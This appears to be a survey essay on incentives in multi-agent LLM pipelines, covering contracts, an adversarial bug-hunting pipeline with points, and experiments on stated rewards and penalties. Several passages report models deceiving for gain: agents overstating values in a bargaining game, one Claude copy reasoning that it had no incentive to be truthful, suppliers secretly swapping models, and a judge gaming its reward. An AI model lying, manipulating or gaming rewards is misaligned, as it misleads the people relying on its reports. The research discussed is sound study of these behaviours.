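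The rival account starts from the economic theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed for people who share a goal but have different information. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to legal, financial, medical and software problems. In one task, the agents must work out a payroll tax, and one of them is told that a worker named George received $5,012. Across eight models and 12 sources of problems, the success rate fell by 22.9 percentage points when the necessary facts were spread over a team instead of given to one model. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find those facts in longer documents.

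No agent in these tests was given a reason to hide anything. The failures came from violating other assumptions that mechanism design usually makes, that participants know their own information and can pass it on without serious limits. An agent with a long filing in its context window may not recognize which sentence matters, and a coordinator may ask too narrow a question. In the finance problems, broader questions improved the sharing of evidence. The two drops cannot be attributed to a single cause, because splitting the facts also changed how the final decision was made.

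*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measures such losses by having two agents each work alone with all the information, then work as a pair with the information divided between them. It subtracts the pair's score from the better of the two solo scores. The result is occasionally negative, meaning the pair did better.

The two accounts imply different fixes. Audits and penalties should help if a reviewer approves untested code because testing brings it no benefit, but not if it approves the code because nobody told it how to run the tests. When one owner writes every prompt in a pipeline, the team account is the better starting point because it explains large failures without assuming a conflict of interest. Conflict is still possible. Training may leave a model with a habit of cutting corners, which would look like moral hazard even if no promise of points could correct it.

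### Agents with different owners

The principal-agent account is much stronger when the agents belong to different businesses. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers a supplier that charges by the token. The supplier earns more if its agent writes too much or overthinks an easy problem, and it saves money if it secretly uses a cheaper model. The proposed contract instead pays the supplier a fraction $\alpha$ of the output's value. The supplier then chooses a model and a token budget, and the most profitable model changes at a certain value of $\alpha$. In simulations calibrated on six pairs of open-weight models, simple learning algorithms settled close to the predicted contracts.

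Here the incentive acts on the supplier. The supplier wants money, receives it, remembers past customers and can refuse the work, so it meets the conditions that its language model does not.

A market also needs an evaluator that the seller can't control. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies agents that sell advice, and proposes that a report may influence the buyer's decision but not the verdict that sets the adviser's pay. That verdict should rest on outside evidence, such as hidden tests or later audits. Honest advice remains the best policy if

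$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon,$$

where $\gamma$ is the extra pay that honesty earns under a clean evaluation, $D$ is the adviser's own stake in the decision, $L$ is how much pay can vary with the verdict, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the adviser's report can shift the verdict's probabilities. With $\gamma = \$30$, $D = \$15$ and $L = \$100$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 is safe, since the right-hand side is $25. At 0.10 it is $35, and the guarantee fails. Higher pay can outweigh the adviser's stake in the decision, but it can't repair an evaluator that is too easy to influence, because $\gamma$ and $L$ rise together.

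A points scheme within a single pipeline has the same weakness if the tally comes from the reviewer's own list of faults.

### How models play when honesty is best

Under an incentive-compatible mechanism, honesty is a participant's best strategy, but the participant may not recognize this. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 27B in second-price auctions with three bidders and item values up to $49. On average, all four models bid too low, by $0.50 to $5.30.

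The same models also ranked four schools for a matching procedure. Students apply to their top choice, schools provisionally keep the highest-priority applicants, and rejected students apply to their next choice. An honest ranking is always best for the student, but on average, the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues then added different explanations and questions to the prompts without changing the rules, and separately tried step-by-step versions of both procedures.

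| Version | Average bid minus value | School pairs in wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| Adds a tree of possible outcomes | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| Adds a short statement of why honesty is safe | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| Asks what the others will do | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| Asks what the others expect the model to do | −$3.47 | 9.1% |
| Asks the model to plan for one rejection | not tested | 7.8% |
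| Asks the model to plan for two rejections | not tested | 5.1% |
| Step-by-step procedure | −$0.49 | 0.0% |

In the auction, the statement of safety included the line "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." The step-by-step auction raised the price gradually and asked each bidder whether to stay in, and the step-by-step matching asked about one school at a time. Explaining the consequences of a choice helped the models, but asking them to anticipate other players mostly made them play worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such questions encourage strategic reasoning where none is needed.

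The effects varied by model. The outcome tree did not help Claude 3.5 Haiku in the auction, and the questions about other players had little effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Average bids can also hide errors in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues deliberately avoided the strongest reasoning models and expected frontier models to master these auctions soon, so the error sizes are out of date. The experiment still shows that an incentive-compatible rule may not produce honest behavior by itself, and that explaining the rule plainly can help more than telling a model to outthink its rivals.

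### What contracts leave out

Even participants who understand the rules perfectly can exploit whatever the rules don't cover. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) analyzes contracts that cannot distinguish every relevant situation. Suppose a contract can refer only to whether code passed its tests, but some passing code needs a security review and the rest should ship at once. Any single rule for passing code will then be wrong in some cases.

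The theorem in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* covers settings in which every available mechanism leaves some chance of a situation where self-interested participants have no efficient equilibrium. In such settings, expected welfare falls short of the best possible by an amount that, in the words of its conference abstract, "no common mechanism can eliminate". The condition already contains much of the conclusion, so the result matters only where the condition holds. The theorem does not apply if the contract can distinguish every relevant situation or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

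Huang and colleagues also tested five models in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to put in, but a contract could refer only to cooperation. The table gives average efficiency scores, where 100 is best.

| Objective in the prompt | No contract | Written contract, not enforced | Contract enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
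| None added | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximize the group's payoff | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

When code enforced the contract, the selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time but skimped on effort, which the contract did not cover. When the game had no hidden effort, the gap between selfish and group-minded agents under an enforced contract shrank from 60 points to 16, too small to distinguish from chance.

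Agents with no added objective did just as well with an unenforced agreement as with an enforced one. Some of the agreement's effect may have come from the discussion that produced it, because agents without a contract could not talk to each other. In simpler games with no contract and no added objective, four of the five models gave almost no weight to the other player's payoff.

Huang and colleagues conclude that developers must build agents to care about others' welfare, but in the experiment that concern came from an instruction in the prompt. The owner of a pipeline can give every agent the same instruction, but each owner in a market controls only its own agents, and one selfish agent can make cooperation collapse.

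## A bug-hunting pipeline with points, worked through

In *How To Be A World-Class Agentic Engineer*, posted on X on March 3, the developer systematicls (2026) describes a bug-finding pipeline that combines points, a rival and a referee. According to the post, agents try to give users what they ask for, so an agent asked to find a bug will report one, "even if it has to engineer one". One solution is a neutral prompt that asks the agent to follow the logic of each component and report all its findings. The other, the pipeline, exploits the agents' eagerness to please by giving three of them opposed goals.

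### Three agents and their points

The finder earns 1 point for a low-impact bug, 5 for a medium one and 10 for a critical one. The skeptic earns a bug's points for disproving it, but loses twice as many if it rejects a real one. The referee reads both reports and decides. Other developers built skill files on this idea. They also score the referee, +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and tell it in its prompt that a correct answer already exists.

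Suppose the finder reports that a date converter rejects February 29 in leap years, and rates the bug at 5 points. The skeptic gains 5 points if it shows that the converter handles the date properly, and loses 10 if it dismisses the report and the bug is real. The referee gains or loses one point either way.

The developer danpeg turned this into *bug-hunt*, a skill for Claude Code that a public directory had listed by March 5. Its instruction file, *Bug Hunt*, has the main agent start each of the three as a separate subagent. The finder searches the code, and the run ends if it finds nothing. Otherwise the skeptic gets the finder's structured list of locations, claims, evidence and points, without the surrounding commentary, and reads the code itself. The referee gets both reports and also reads the code. The main agent then shows the user the confirmed bugs and puts the dismissed ones in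 a collapsed section.

Another skill file, *Adversarial Review*, contains all three prompts in full. Each combines points with plain orders.

| Agent | Plain order | Stated points |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | "Report EVERY finding, even uncertain ones" | +1, +5 or +10 for each real finding |
| Skeptic | "aggressively challenge weak findings" | The bug's points for a correct dismissal, minus double for a wrong one |
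| Referee | Give a verdict, a confidence level and reasons | +1 if correct, −1 if wrong |

### The best strategy for each agent

Assume for now that each agent cares only about its points and that someone awards them correctly.

A finding worth $V$ points, with probability $p$ of being real, earns the finder $pV$ points on average. That is never negative, so the finder should report everything it can think of. If its own severity rating sets the points, it should also call every bug critical. *Bug Hunter*, a later variant by codexstar69, takes points from the finder for false reports. If a false report lost as many points as a real one earned, the finder would report only findings that were more likely real than not. The list would contain fewer false reports, but the skeptic would never see some real bugs that the finder had doubted.

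The skeptic has to weigh a gain against a loss. Let $q$ be the probability that a finding is false. Accepting it brings nothing, and dismissing it brings $V$ with probability $q$ and costs $2V$ with probability $1-q$. The skeptic should therefore dismiss when

$$qV > 2V(1-q), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If the penalty is $k$ times the reward, the threshold is

$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

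With no penalty for wrong dismissals, the skeptic should dismiss everything that has any chance of being false. If the penalty equals the reward for a correct dismissal, the skeptic should dismiss only what has more than a 1/2 chance of being false. If the penalty is nine times the reward, that threshold rises to 9/10.

The value of the bug, $V$, cancels out, so the skeptic needs the same two-thirds confidence to dismiss a critical bug as a minor one. Wrongly dismissing a critical bug loses 20 points, ten times the penalty for a minor bug, but the reward for a correct dismissal is also ten times larger. The skeptic would be more cautious about critical bugs only if the penalty for them were a larger multiple of the reward.

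Two variants write this calculation into the skeptic's prompt. b-open-io's *Hunter / Skeptic / Referee* includes the formula and tells the skeptic to dismiss a finding only when its confidence exceeds 67%. An agent can follow that instruction even if the points don't influence it. But the agent supplies the confidence figure itself, and the procedure doesn't check whether about 70% of the findings it judges false with 70% confidence are actually false.

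codexstar69, in *Skeptic*, uses the same threshold and adds a special rule for critical bugs: the agent must read every cross-referenced file before dismissing one. That rule supplies caution that the points do not. Another line asks the skeptic to reconsider any dismissal with an expected value below 2 points. The expected value is $V(3q-2)$, which for a 1-point bug can never exceed 1, so the skeptic would have to reconsider every dismissal of a minor bug. For a 5-point bug the line raises the threshold to 80%, and for a critical bug only to about 73%. The least important bugs get the most protection.

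The referee gains as many points for a correct verdict as it loses for a wrong one, so it should reject a finding when the probability that it is false exceeds 1/2. In danpeg's version, the referee rules on every finding, so this threshold determines the final list and the skeptic matters mainly through its arguments. In *Adversarial Review*, the referee rules only on disputed findings. If the skeptic and the referee both judged a finding 60% likely to be false, it would stay on the list in *Adversarial Review* because the skeptic would not dispute it, but the referee would reject it under danpeg's rules.

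### Sixty findings, fifteen of them real

The invented figures below show how much the threshold can matter. The finder has reported 60 bugs, 15 real and 45 false, each worth one point. Precision is the share of the remaining findings that are real. Recall is the share of the 15 real bugs that remain.

| Skeptic's rule | False findings dismissed | Real bugs dismissed | Findings left | Precision | Recall | Skeptic's points |
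|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 60 (15 real) | 25% | 100% | 0 |
| Dismiss above 2/3 | 36 | 2 | 22 (13 real) | 59% | 87% | 32 |
| Dismiss above 1/2 | 42 | 6 | 12 (9 real) | 75% | 60% | 30 |
| Dismiss everything | 45 | 15 | 0 | none | 0% | 15 |

Ten findings lie between the two thresholds, six false and four real. The skeptic gains 6 points and loses 8 by dismissing them, so the lower threshold scores worse. The higher threshold leaves a developer ten more reports to read, including the four real bugs, so the developer's choice depends on how bad a missed bug is compared with a wasted half hour. If all 60 findings were worth ten points each, the scores would be 320 and 300, but the skeptic's best choices would be the same.

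The last row shows a weakness in the scheme. A skeptic that dismisses everything without opening a file still earns 15 points, because more than two thirds of the findings are false. Something similar can happen with real rewards. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), researchers trained a model to judge whether programs were correct, and in one run rewarded it only for matching the reference verdict. Its reward rose during training, but its validation accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. The reference verdict was a rejection for 85% of the training programs, so the model had probably learned to guess the more common answer.

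The same researchers also trained the model with a penalty for accepting bad programs. The share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 83.7% to 86.7%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 80.3% to 69.0%. This is the same tradeoff as in the table.

The share of findings that are real varies widely in practice. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a system for finding security flaws in which a bot built only to disprove findings cut false positives from 80% to 60%. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) told a panel of models to check samples of bug reports from nine models by building a working demonstration of each bug. The panel judged about 85% of the reports valid. At that rate, 51 of the 60 findings would be real, and a skeptic that dismissed all 60 would lose 93 points.

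### Bugs that never reach the skeptic

Recall in the table covers only bugs that the finder reported. On large projects the finder's list omits some bugs, although systematicls treats it as a superset of all possible bugs.

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 code repositories containing 4,068 known bugs and asked them to find and fix as many as they could, with no hints. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7%. On a subset of 20 repositories, its score rose from 4.8% to 75.3% when the researchers supplied the text of the original bug reports. Most of the difficulty was in finding the bugs, and adding a skeptic or referee doesn't recover bugs that the finder missed.

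Paina and colleagues tested whether agents could find 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 repositories had fixed over 18 months. Agents asked to audit a whole repository found fewer than 1% of them. Splitting the files into small groups, each with its own session, raised that share roughly tenfold, and the best configuration found 20.8%. Both studies count only bugs that maintainers eventually fixed, so they understate how many real bugs the agents found, but they still show that a long list of reported bugs can be far from complete.

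In *PROBE*, models that reported more also found more of the known bugs, while precision changed little. That gives some support to telling the finder to over-report. But the longer lists came from narrower assignments, stronger models and more reasoning effort, and the study did not compare prompts with and without points.

### A score that nobody keeps

danpeg calls the scoring "load-bearing" because it exploits "each agent's desire to maximize its score". However, the instruction file has no step that calculates or stores a score. *Adversarial Bug Hunt*, a skill file with the same design, says outright that the numbers are a prompt technique and "are not tracked". The finder's run is over before the skeptic starts, so the finder never learns how many points it earned. The scheme therefore fails all of Su's conditions for a real incentive, and codexstar69's claim that the scoring creates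 a "self-correcting equilibrium" has nothing behind it unless the words alone move the agents.

*Adversarial Review* includes the line "You have access to the ground truth" in the referee's prompt, then tells the user that this is untrue but makes the referee more careful. *Find Bugs* instead uses "I have the ground truth", which says that the user has the answers. Neither file tests whether either wording helps, or which works better. Telling a model that it has answers it cannot see might just as easily make it sound more certain.

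Nobody could award the points correctly without an answer key, because the skeptic's penalty also depends on whether a bug was real. If the referee's verdict were used instead, the skeptic would earn points for persuading the referee. This is Della Penna's problem of an evaluator that the rewarded party can influence.

### Other reasons the pipeline might work

The pipeline may still work. An adaptation of systematicls's thread credits it with "remarkably high fidelity in practice" but gives no figures, and some users may well get better reports from it than from a single prompt. *Adversarial Review* itself advises that one neutral prompt is usually enough for simple reviews. No known controlled test removes only the points, so any success has several possible explanations.

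One is that something reads the findings a second time. *PatchGuru* (2026) describes a tool that looks for bugs in proposed code changes and then reviews its own results, without a rival agent. Across 400 changes, removing that self-review raised the number of warnings from 39 to 195 and cut precision from 0.62 to 0.13, while the estimated number of real bugs rose only from 24 to 25.

Separate contexts may also help, because a skeptic that never saw the finder's reasoning is less likely to adopt its assumptions. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) cites experiments by Song in which review in a fresh context beat review in the same session, but further rounds made the results worse. These pipelines only partly separate contexts, though. b-open-io says that the referee "cannot see the Skeptic's skepticism", but gives the referee the skeptic's full report.

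The instructions to over-report and to challenge findings might also be enough without any points. In addition, codexstar69's skeptic has a list of finding types to dismiss at once, an instruction to read the code at every reported location, and a tool for checking claims about software libraries against their documentation. If that skeptic does well, its points are among the less likely causes.

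### Requiring a failing test

Some variants rely on a test instead of a verdict. A failing test runs the code on a particular input and shows that it does the wrong thing. For the date converter, the test could pass in February 29, 2028 and check the output.

*Adversarial Bug-Hunt Pattern* uses no points. Each finder looks for one class of bug, such as errors at the edge of a range or missing permission checks. At least two skeptics then try to refute each finding from different angles, and a majority can drop it. A surviving finding counts as a bug only once a failing test reproduces it. Skeptics who are uncertain answer "not a bug", whereas under the double penalty codexstar69's skeptic is supposed to accept a finding when unsure. A lenient skeptic makes more sense when a test comes next, because a false finding then wastes a test run instead of a developer's time.

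codexstar69's pipeline uses tests differently. It runs a project's existing tests after each automatic fix and reverts any fix that breaks them. That protects working code, but it doesn't show that there was a bug to fix. A harmless edit to code that was already correct would pass.

In Agarwal's own project, an attempt to reproduce a bug exposed an error that ten reviewers had missed. Over 31 days, agents searched seven targets, including security libraries and compilers, for defects. Other agents, told to disprove each candidate, eliminated about 79% of roughly 171. In an early campaign with more than 80 agents, ten reviewers unanimously confirmed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would supposedly have let an attacker learn secrets from the way it handled malformed messages. A fresh agent then compiled the library and ran three test cases. The flaw would have made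 the responses differ, but they were identical, so it did not exist. Agarwal then made an empirical check a standard stage. The practitioner's account *we ran a 3 source bug hunt* describes a similar failure without such a check, in which eleven verification stages accumulated false positives because all the validators were Claude models.

Agarwal did not test the parts of the method separately, and the rules changed during the project, so the 79% can't be credited to the orders to disprove. Tests can also be wrong. One of the project's demonstrations detected a flaw in its own calculation instead of in the library. *Adversarial Bug-Hunt Pattern* guards against a different mistake, in which the test expects something the developers never intended. It has agents first look for an existing test that treats the suspicious behavior as correct.

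A reproduction requirement also doesn't help when the skeptics reject a real bug before anyone tries to reproduce it. Agarwal's reviewers unanimously dismissed an overflow in lcms2, a color-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that an attacker could not plausibly deliver. After a human overrode the decision, an agent told to look for a way to make the attack work found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger. The bug now has an entry in the public catalog of security vulnerabilities.

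## Do models respond to stated rewards, penalties and threats?

The skeptic's double penalty in the bug hunt can work only if language models respond to stakes that exist purely as text. Researchers have tested promised money, charitable prizes, penalties for wrong answers and performance targets, with considerably different results for each.

### Tips, threats and emotional appeals

The practice of offering models rewards or threatening them began with anecdotes. In spring 2023, soon after developers could build on ChatGPT, one of them found that a death threat in the system prompt seemed to make a chatbot follow a long list of rules. Later that year, a social media post suggested that models give better answers when the user offers a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested this claim on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Some prompts ended with a promise of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000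 "for a perfect response!" and another ended with "I won't tip by the way."

Researchers soon studied emotional appeals too. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Li and colleagues in which cues about emotion or importance improved models' performance.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so someone who offers it a tip and gets a better reply may have seen only chance. People are also more likely to share a trick that seemed to work than one that didn't, which helps explain why people believed in these tricks. The newer tests are a better guide because the models of 2023 are long out of date.

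### Promised pay

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. The tasks included adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and solving small Sudokus. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts, so each prompt's average below covers 3,680 answers.

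| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 68.5% |
| Says there is no pay | 68.1% |
| Promises $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", no pay | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |

The promise of pay had no detectable effect. Individual models showed no pattern either, since a model that did slightly better on one task when promised pay often did slightly worse on another.

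The test left limited room for an effect to show. With the neutral prompt, the models averaged between 90% and 100% on four of the eight tasks. They did badly on Sudoku (25.0%), counting zeros (27.2%) and copying strings of symbols (37.0%), but some of those failures may come from limits that extra care can't overcome, such as misreading an image. Belotti and colleagues also capped each response at 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, and marked longer responses wrong. If pay had made a model think longer, the cap could have hidden the benefit.

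Some of the paper's printed p-values are above 1, which is impossible, so its statistics need correcting. As printed, the estimates do not rule out a gain of up to about 4.5 percentage points on a task that a model gets right half the time. A larger effect is unlikely, at least on tasks like these.

Belotti and colleagues overstate the case when they explain the result by saying that each query triggers a fixed computation, so a model has no effort to adjust. A model can write a longer or shorter answer, and a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, can use more or fewer tokens on those steps. Other experiments have changed the length and quality of models' work by changing only the prompt.

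### Preferred outcomes and direct requests

Money may be the wrong reward for a language model, so Zhou and Ackerman first measured which outcomes each model preferred. They repeatedly asked seven models to choose between two outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people from one country or 1,000 from another, or adopting one policy or another. Each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking, which correctly predicted about 94% of further choices.

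The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three judge models compared the two pieces without seeing the prize. Zhou and Ackerman also ran other comparisons with the same kinds of task.

| Comparison | Share of decided pairs won by the first version |
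|---|---|
| Preferred prize against less preferred prize | 51.2% |
| Preferred prize against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Direct appeal to do well against the same prompt without it | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause as the prize against no stated prize | 40.5% |

The preferred prizes had no detectable effect. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. The result was the same when a model ranked the two outcomes further apart and when the models could reason before writing their essays.

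The direct appeal, by contrast, improved the judged quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It stressed the importance of the competition and the need to perform well, so it was partly an emotional appeal and partly an instruction, and the experiment does not separate the two. Some of the gain may also come from length. The appeal added about 66 words to the average incident report, and the judges tended to prefer longer pieces. In translation, where extra length is less useful, the share fell to 61.8%. But a separate model that scored specific qualities also rated the translations as more fluent, so the improvement did not come only from added length.

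*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, by placing short texts before a wide range of tasks. Texts that promised $1,000, threatened punishment or appealed to guilt all raised the models' ratings of their own motivation. Their effects on the work were mixed and depended on the model and the text. An agent may therefore say that a bonus motivated it even if its work did not improve.

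Two of the behavioral results were more consistent. In four of the five models, the threat of losing money raised ratings of effort and performance more than the promise of a reward did. Texts that called the task futile or meaningless reliably reduced effort, quality and length, but one of these texts stated that there was "no point in trying hard", so the models may have been following an instruction. Promises and threats also made the models more likely to choose a task over an alternative, but agents in a pipeline rarely have that choice.

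### Penalties for wrong answers

Scoring rules allow a stricter test because we can calculate the best response to them. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and declining to answer earns nothing. By the formula behind the skeptic's two-thirds threshold, a model that loses 10 points for a wrong answer should answer only when it is at least 91% sure. If it loses 100 points, it should be about 99% sure.

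Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models with penalties of up to 100. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions, the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed little.

The models fell far short of the best policy. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.537 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. When the researchers overrode its decisions and applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence, its score rose to −0.087. All ten models improved under this procedure, but none reached zero, the score for declining every question. Their stated confidence contained useful information but was too high.

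*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used multiple-choice questions with rewards and penalties ranging from +1 and −8 to +8 and −1. If refusing earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is at least about 89% confident under the first pair, or 11% under the second. A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so under the second pair a model should never refuse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the frontier models in that experiment refused more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximized their scores. They chose better when the researchers presented the decision alone, or split it into answering the question, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

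In a separate case study that Moon describes, Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models directly how confident they had to be to answer a question. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had declined every question.

Moon's own experiment compares the effect of a stated threshold with the effect of the wording around it. The prompt told a model to decline a question unless its chance of being right reached the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion weights), with and without a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, adding that line raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models decline more often, but the share fell by 0.8 percentage points with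 the line and by 5.5 points without it.

Four models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions barely changed, even though they had more room to decline than the model that already declined 93%. The line was also imprecise. With it, the small models answered only 7% of the questions at the 50% threshold. By applying the threshold in code to a corrected confidence score, Moon could release answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were correct.

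Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found a similar contrast in commercial models. They removed the correct option from mathematics questions, so the right response was to abstain. The table shows how often each model picked a wrong option, counting only questions it had consistently solved when the correct option was present. In the first three columns, the prompt told the model to abstain if no option was valid. In the last column, the prompt included the one-point penalty but not that instruction.

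| Model | Instruction, penalty 0.5 | Instruction, penalty 1 | Instruction, penalty 2 | No instruction, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.2% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.5% | 13.6% | 12.1% | 21.7% |

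Quadrupling the penalty had almost no effect, while adding one plain sentence removed between about a third and two thirds of the errors. The flat response to the penalty is weaker evidence than it seems that models ignore penalties. A correct answer earned four points, so under the three penalties it was worth answering only above 11%, 20% and 33% confidence. At all three penalty levels, a model that was fairly sure of a wrong option should have chosen it, and one that knew every option was wrong should have abstained.

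These results are evidence against relying on the skeptic's double penalty. They also cast doubt on b-open-io's version, which writes the 67% threshold into the prompt, because Moon tested something similar. A frontier model may follow the threshold better than a small model does, but a developer who wants fewer wrong dismissals has more reason to trust a concrete instruction, such as "if you are unsure, accept the finding".

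The developer could also ask the skeptic for a confidence figure and let code apply the cutoff, but this is only as reliable as the figure. When Moon corrected the confidence scores using one set of questions and applied the correction to a harder set, the results at the 75% threshold were worse than declining every question. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a similar problem with a second model trained to decide which answers to release. On one set of questions, it released more answers than a simple confidence filter (30.9% against 20.2%), with fewer errors among them. On another, it did worse than releasing no answers. They also gave the same answering model a modest amount of training with real rewards that followed the stated rule. They found no consistent gain, so even rewards that changed the model's weights did not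 reliably teach it to use the number in the prompt.

### New rules and restated goals

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) suggest why some incentives work and others don't. They ran 13,590 scenarios with six models in six environments and measured manipulation, which they define as distorting, withholding or arranging information so that others cannot make an informed decision.

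In Bargaining, two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each says it values them, so an agent can get more by overstating. In Committee, one member has a private tie to a candidate. In Village, agents can keep tokens for themselves instead of adding them to a shared pool. The agent in Debate argues for a false claim, the agent in Sales answers questions about a product that may be defective, and the agent in Inbox Triage sorts email for a manager under pressure to hide certain topics.

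In each environment, Zaman and colleagues varied the framing (from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission), the incentive (none, moderate or high) and how hard it was to succeed honestly. For each feature, they calculated a slope, the change in manipulation from one level to the next. The table averages these slopes across the models, ignoring whether manipulation rose or fell. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

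| Environment | Strongest incentive in the prompt | Paper's category | Incentive slope | Largest slope in that environment | Incentive slope as share of largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Expected penalty of 250 for a misstated value | New rule | 0.250 | 0.250 (incentive) | 100% |
| Committee | Performance depends mainly on the favored candidate winning | New rule | 0.181 | 0.603 (difficulty) | 30% |
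| Inbox Triage | Messages on one topic count against the agent's metric | Restated goal | 0.079 | 0.104 (framing) | 76% |
| Village | Final token balance is the only metric | Restated goal | 0.054 | 0.168 (framing) | 32% |
| Debate | Change in the jurors' beliefs is the only metric | Restated goal | 0.014 | 0.056 (difficulty) | 25% |
| Sales | 100 points per sale | Restated goal | 0.010 | 0.087 (difficulty) | 11% |

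Zaman and colleagues conclude that an incentive affects behavior when it adds a new rule about rewards, and has no effect when it restates a goal the agent already has. They developed this idea on five environments. Before running the sixth, Inbox Triage, they predicted that its average incentive slope would be below 0.10, and it was 0.079.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The penalty in Bargaining also reached the models as text. It counted toward the game score, but the models themselves gained and lost nothing, so the environment shows that a stated penalty can change behavior without a real payoff. Committee fits the claim even less well, because the paper's appendix lists its incentive as verbal, with no change to any reward, and the incentive's wording closely resembles that in Debate.

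The two groups also depend on comparing slopes across environments, although the paper warns that the slopes' sizes are not comparable. Relative to the strongest feature in each environment, the incentive mattered about as much in Committee as in Village, which the paper puts in the other group. Inbox Triage ranks second by that measure.

The Inbox Triage average also combines high and low slopes. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an incentive slope of 0.203 and Grok 4 had one of 0.187, both higher than the Committee average. The other four models were at or below 0.042. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to hide messages in nearly every condition and GPT-5.5 rarely hid any, so their slopes provide little evidence of how they would respond to an incentive they were willing to act on.

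Zaman and colleagues used only one wording for each level of incentive. They did test paraphrases of the framing in Bargaining and Sales, and the results were stable. The identity of two models is also uncertain, because the appendix lists the models labelled GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro under the technical names of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

A narrower conclusion still holds. Telling an agent that its goal is also its performance metric often adds little, because the goal is already in the prompt. A stated incentive can have more effect if it gives the agent new information, such as which action now scores best or which outcome the developer favors. This would make the high slopes for Gemini and Grok less surprising, because the statement that messages on one topic would count against the metric was arguably a new rule, even if the paper calls it something else.

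### Why some stated stakes work

Much of this evidence fits ordinary instruction-following. The appeal to perform well, the "I abstain" line and the order to abstain when no option is valid all specify what the model should do or how well. A promise of $0.50 adds no instruction to a prompt that already asks for accurate answers. If models are simply following instructions, the size of a reward should matter little and the description of the desired behavior should matter a lot, which is roughly what Kim and Jung found.

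In Bargaining, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying when the penalty made lying a losing strategy. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that did not reason before answering, hardly changed. Instruction-following does not easily explain these results, which suggest that the reasoning models compared the payoffs, as GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to do in Malenfant's game about revealing hazards. In one published conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.7, the penalty was zero. One copy, whose true value was 1, began by noting that it therefore had no mechanical incentive to be truthful. The other copy later pointed out that it would lose nothing by overstating, and it finally claimed a value of 80.

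The comparison included only one model that did not reason, so it can't establish that reasoning made the difference. Reasoning was not enough in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 made the decision implied by its own stated confidence only 12% of the time at high penalties, the lowest figure of the ten models. One likely reason for the different results is that the Bargaining prompt gave the penalty and the agent's own valuation as numbers, whereas a model deciding whether to answer a question also has to estimate its own chance of being right.

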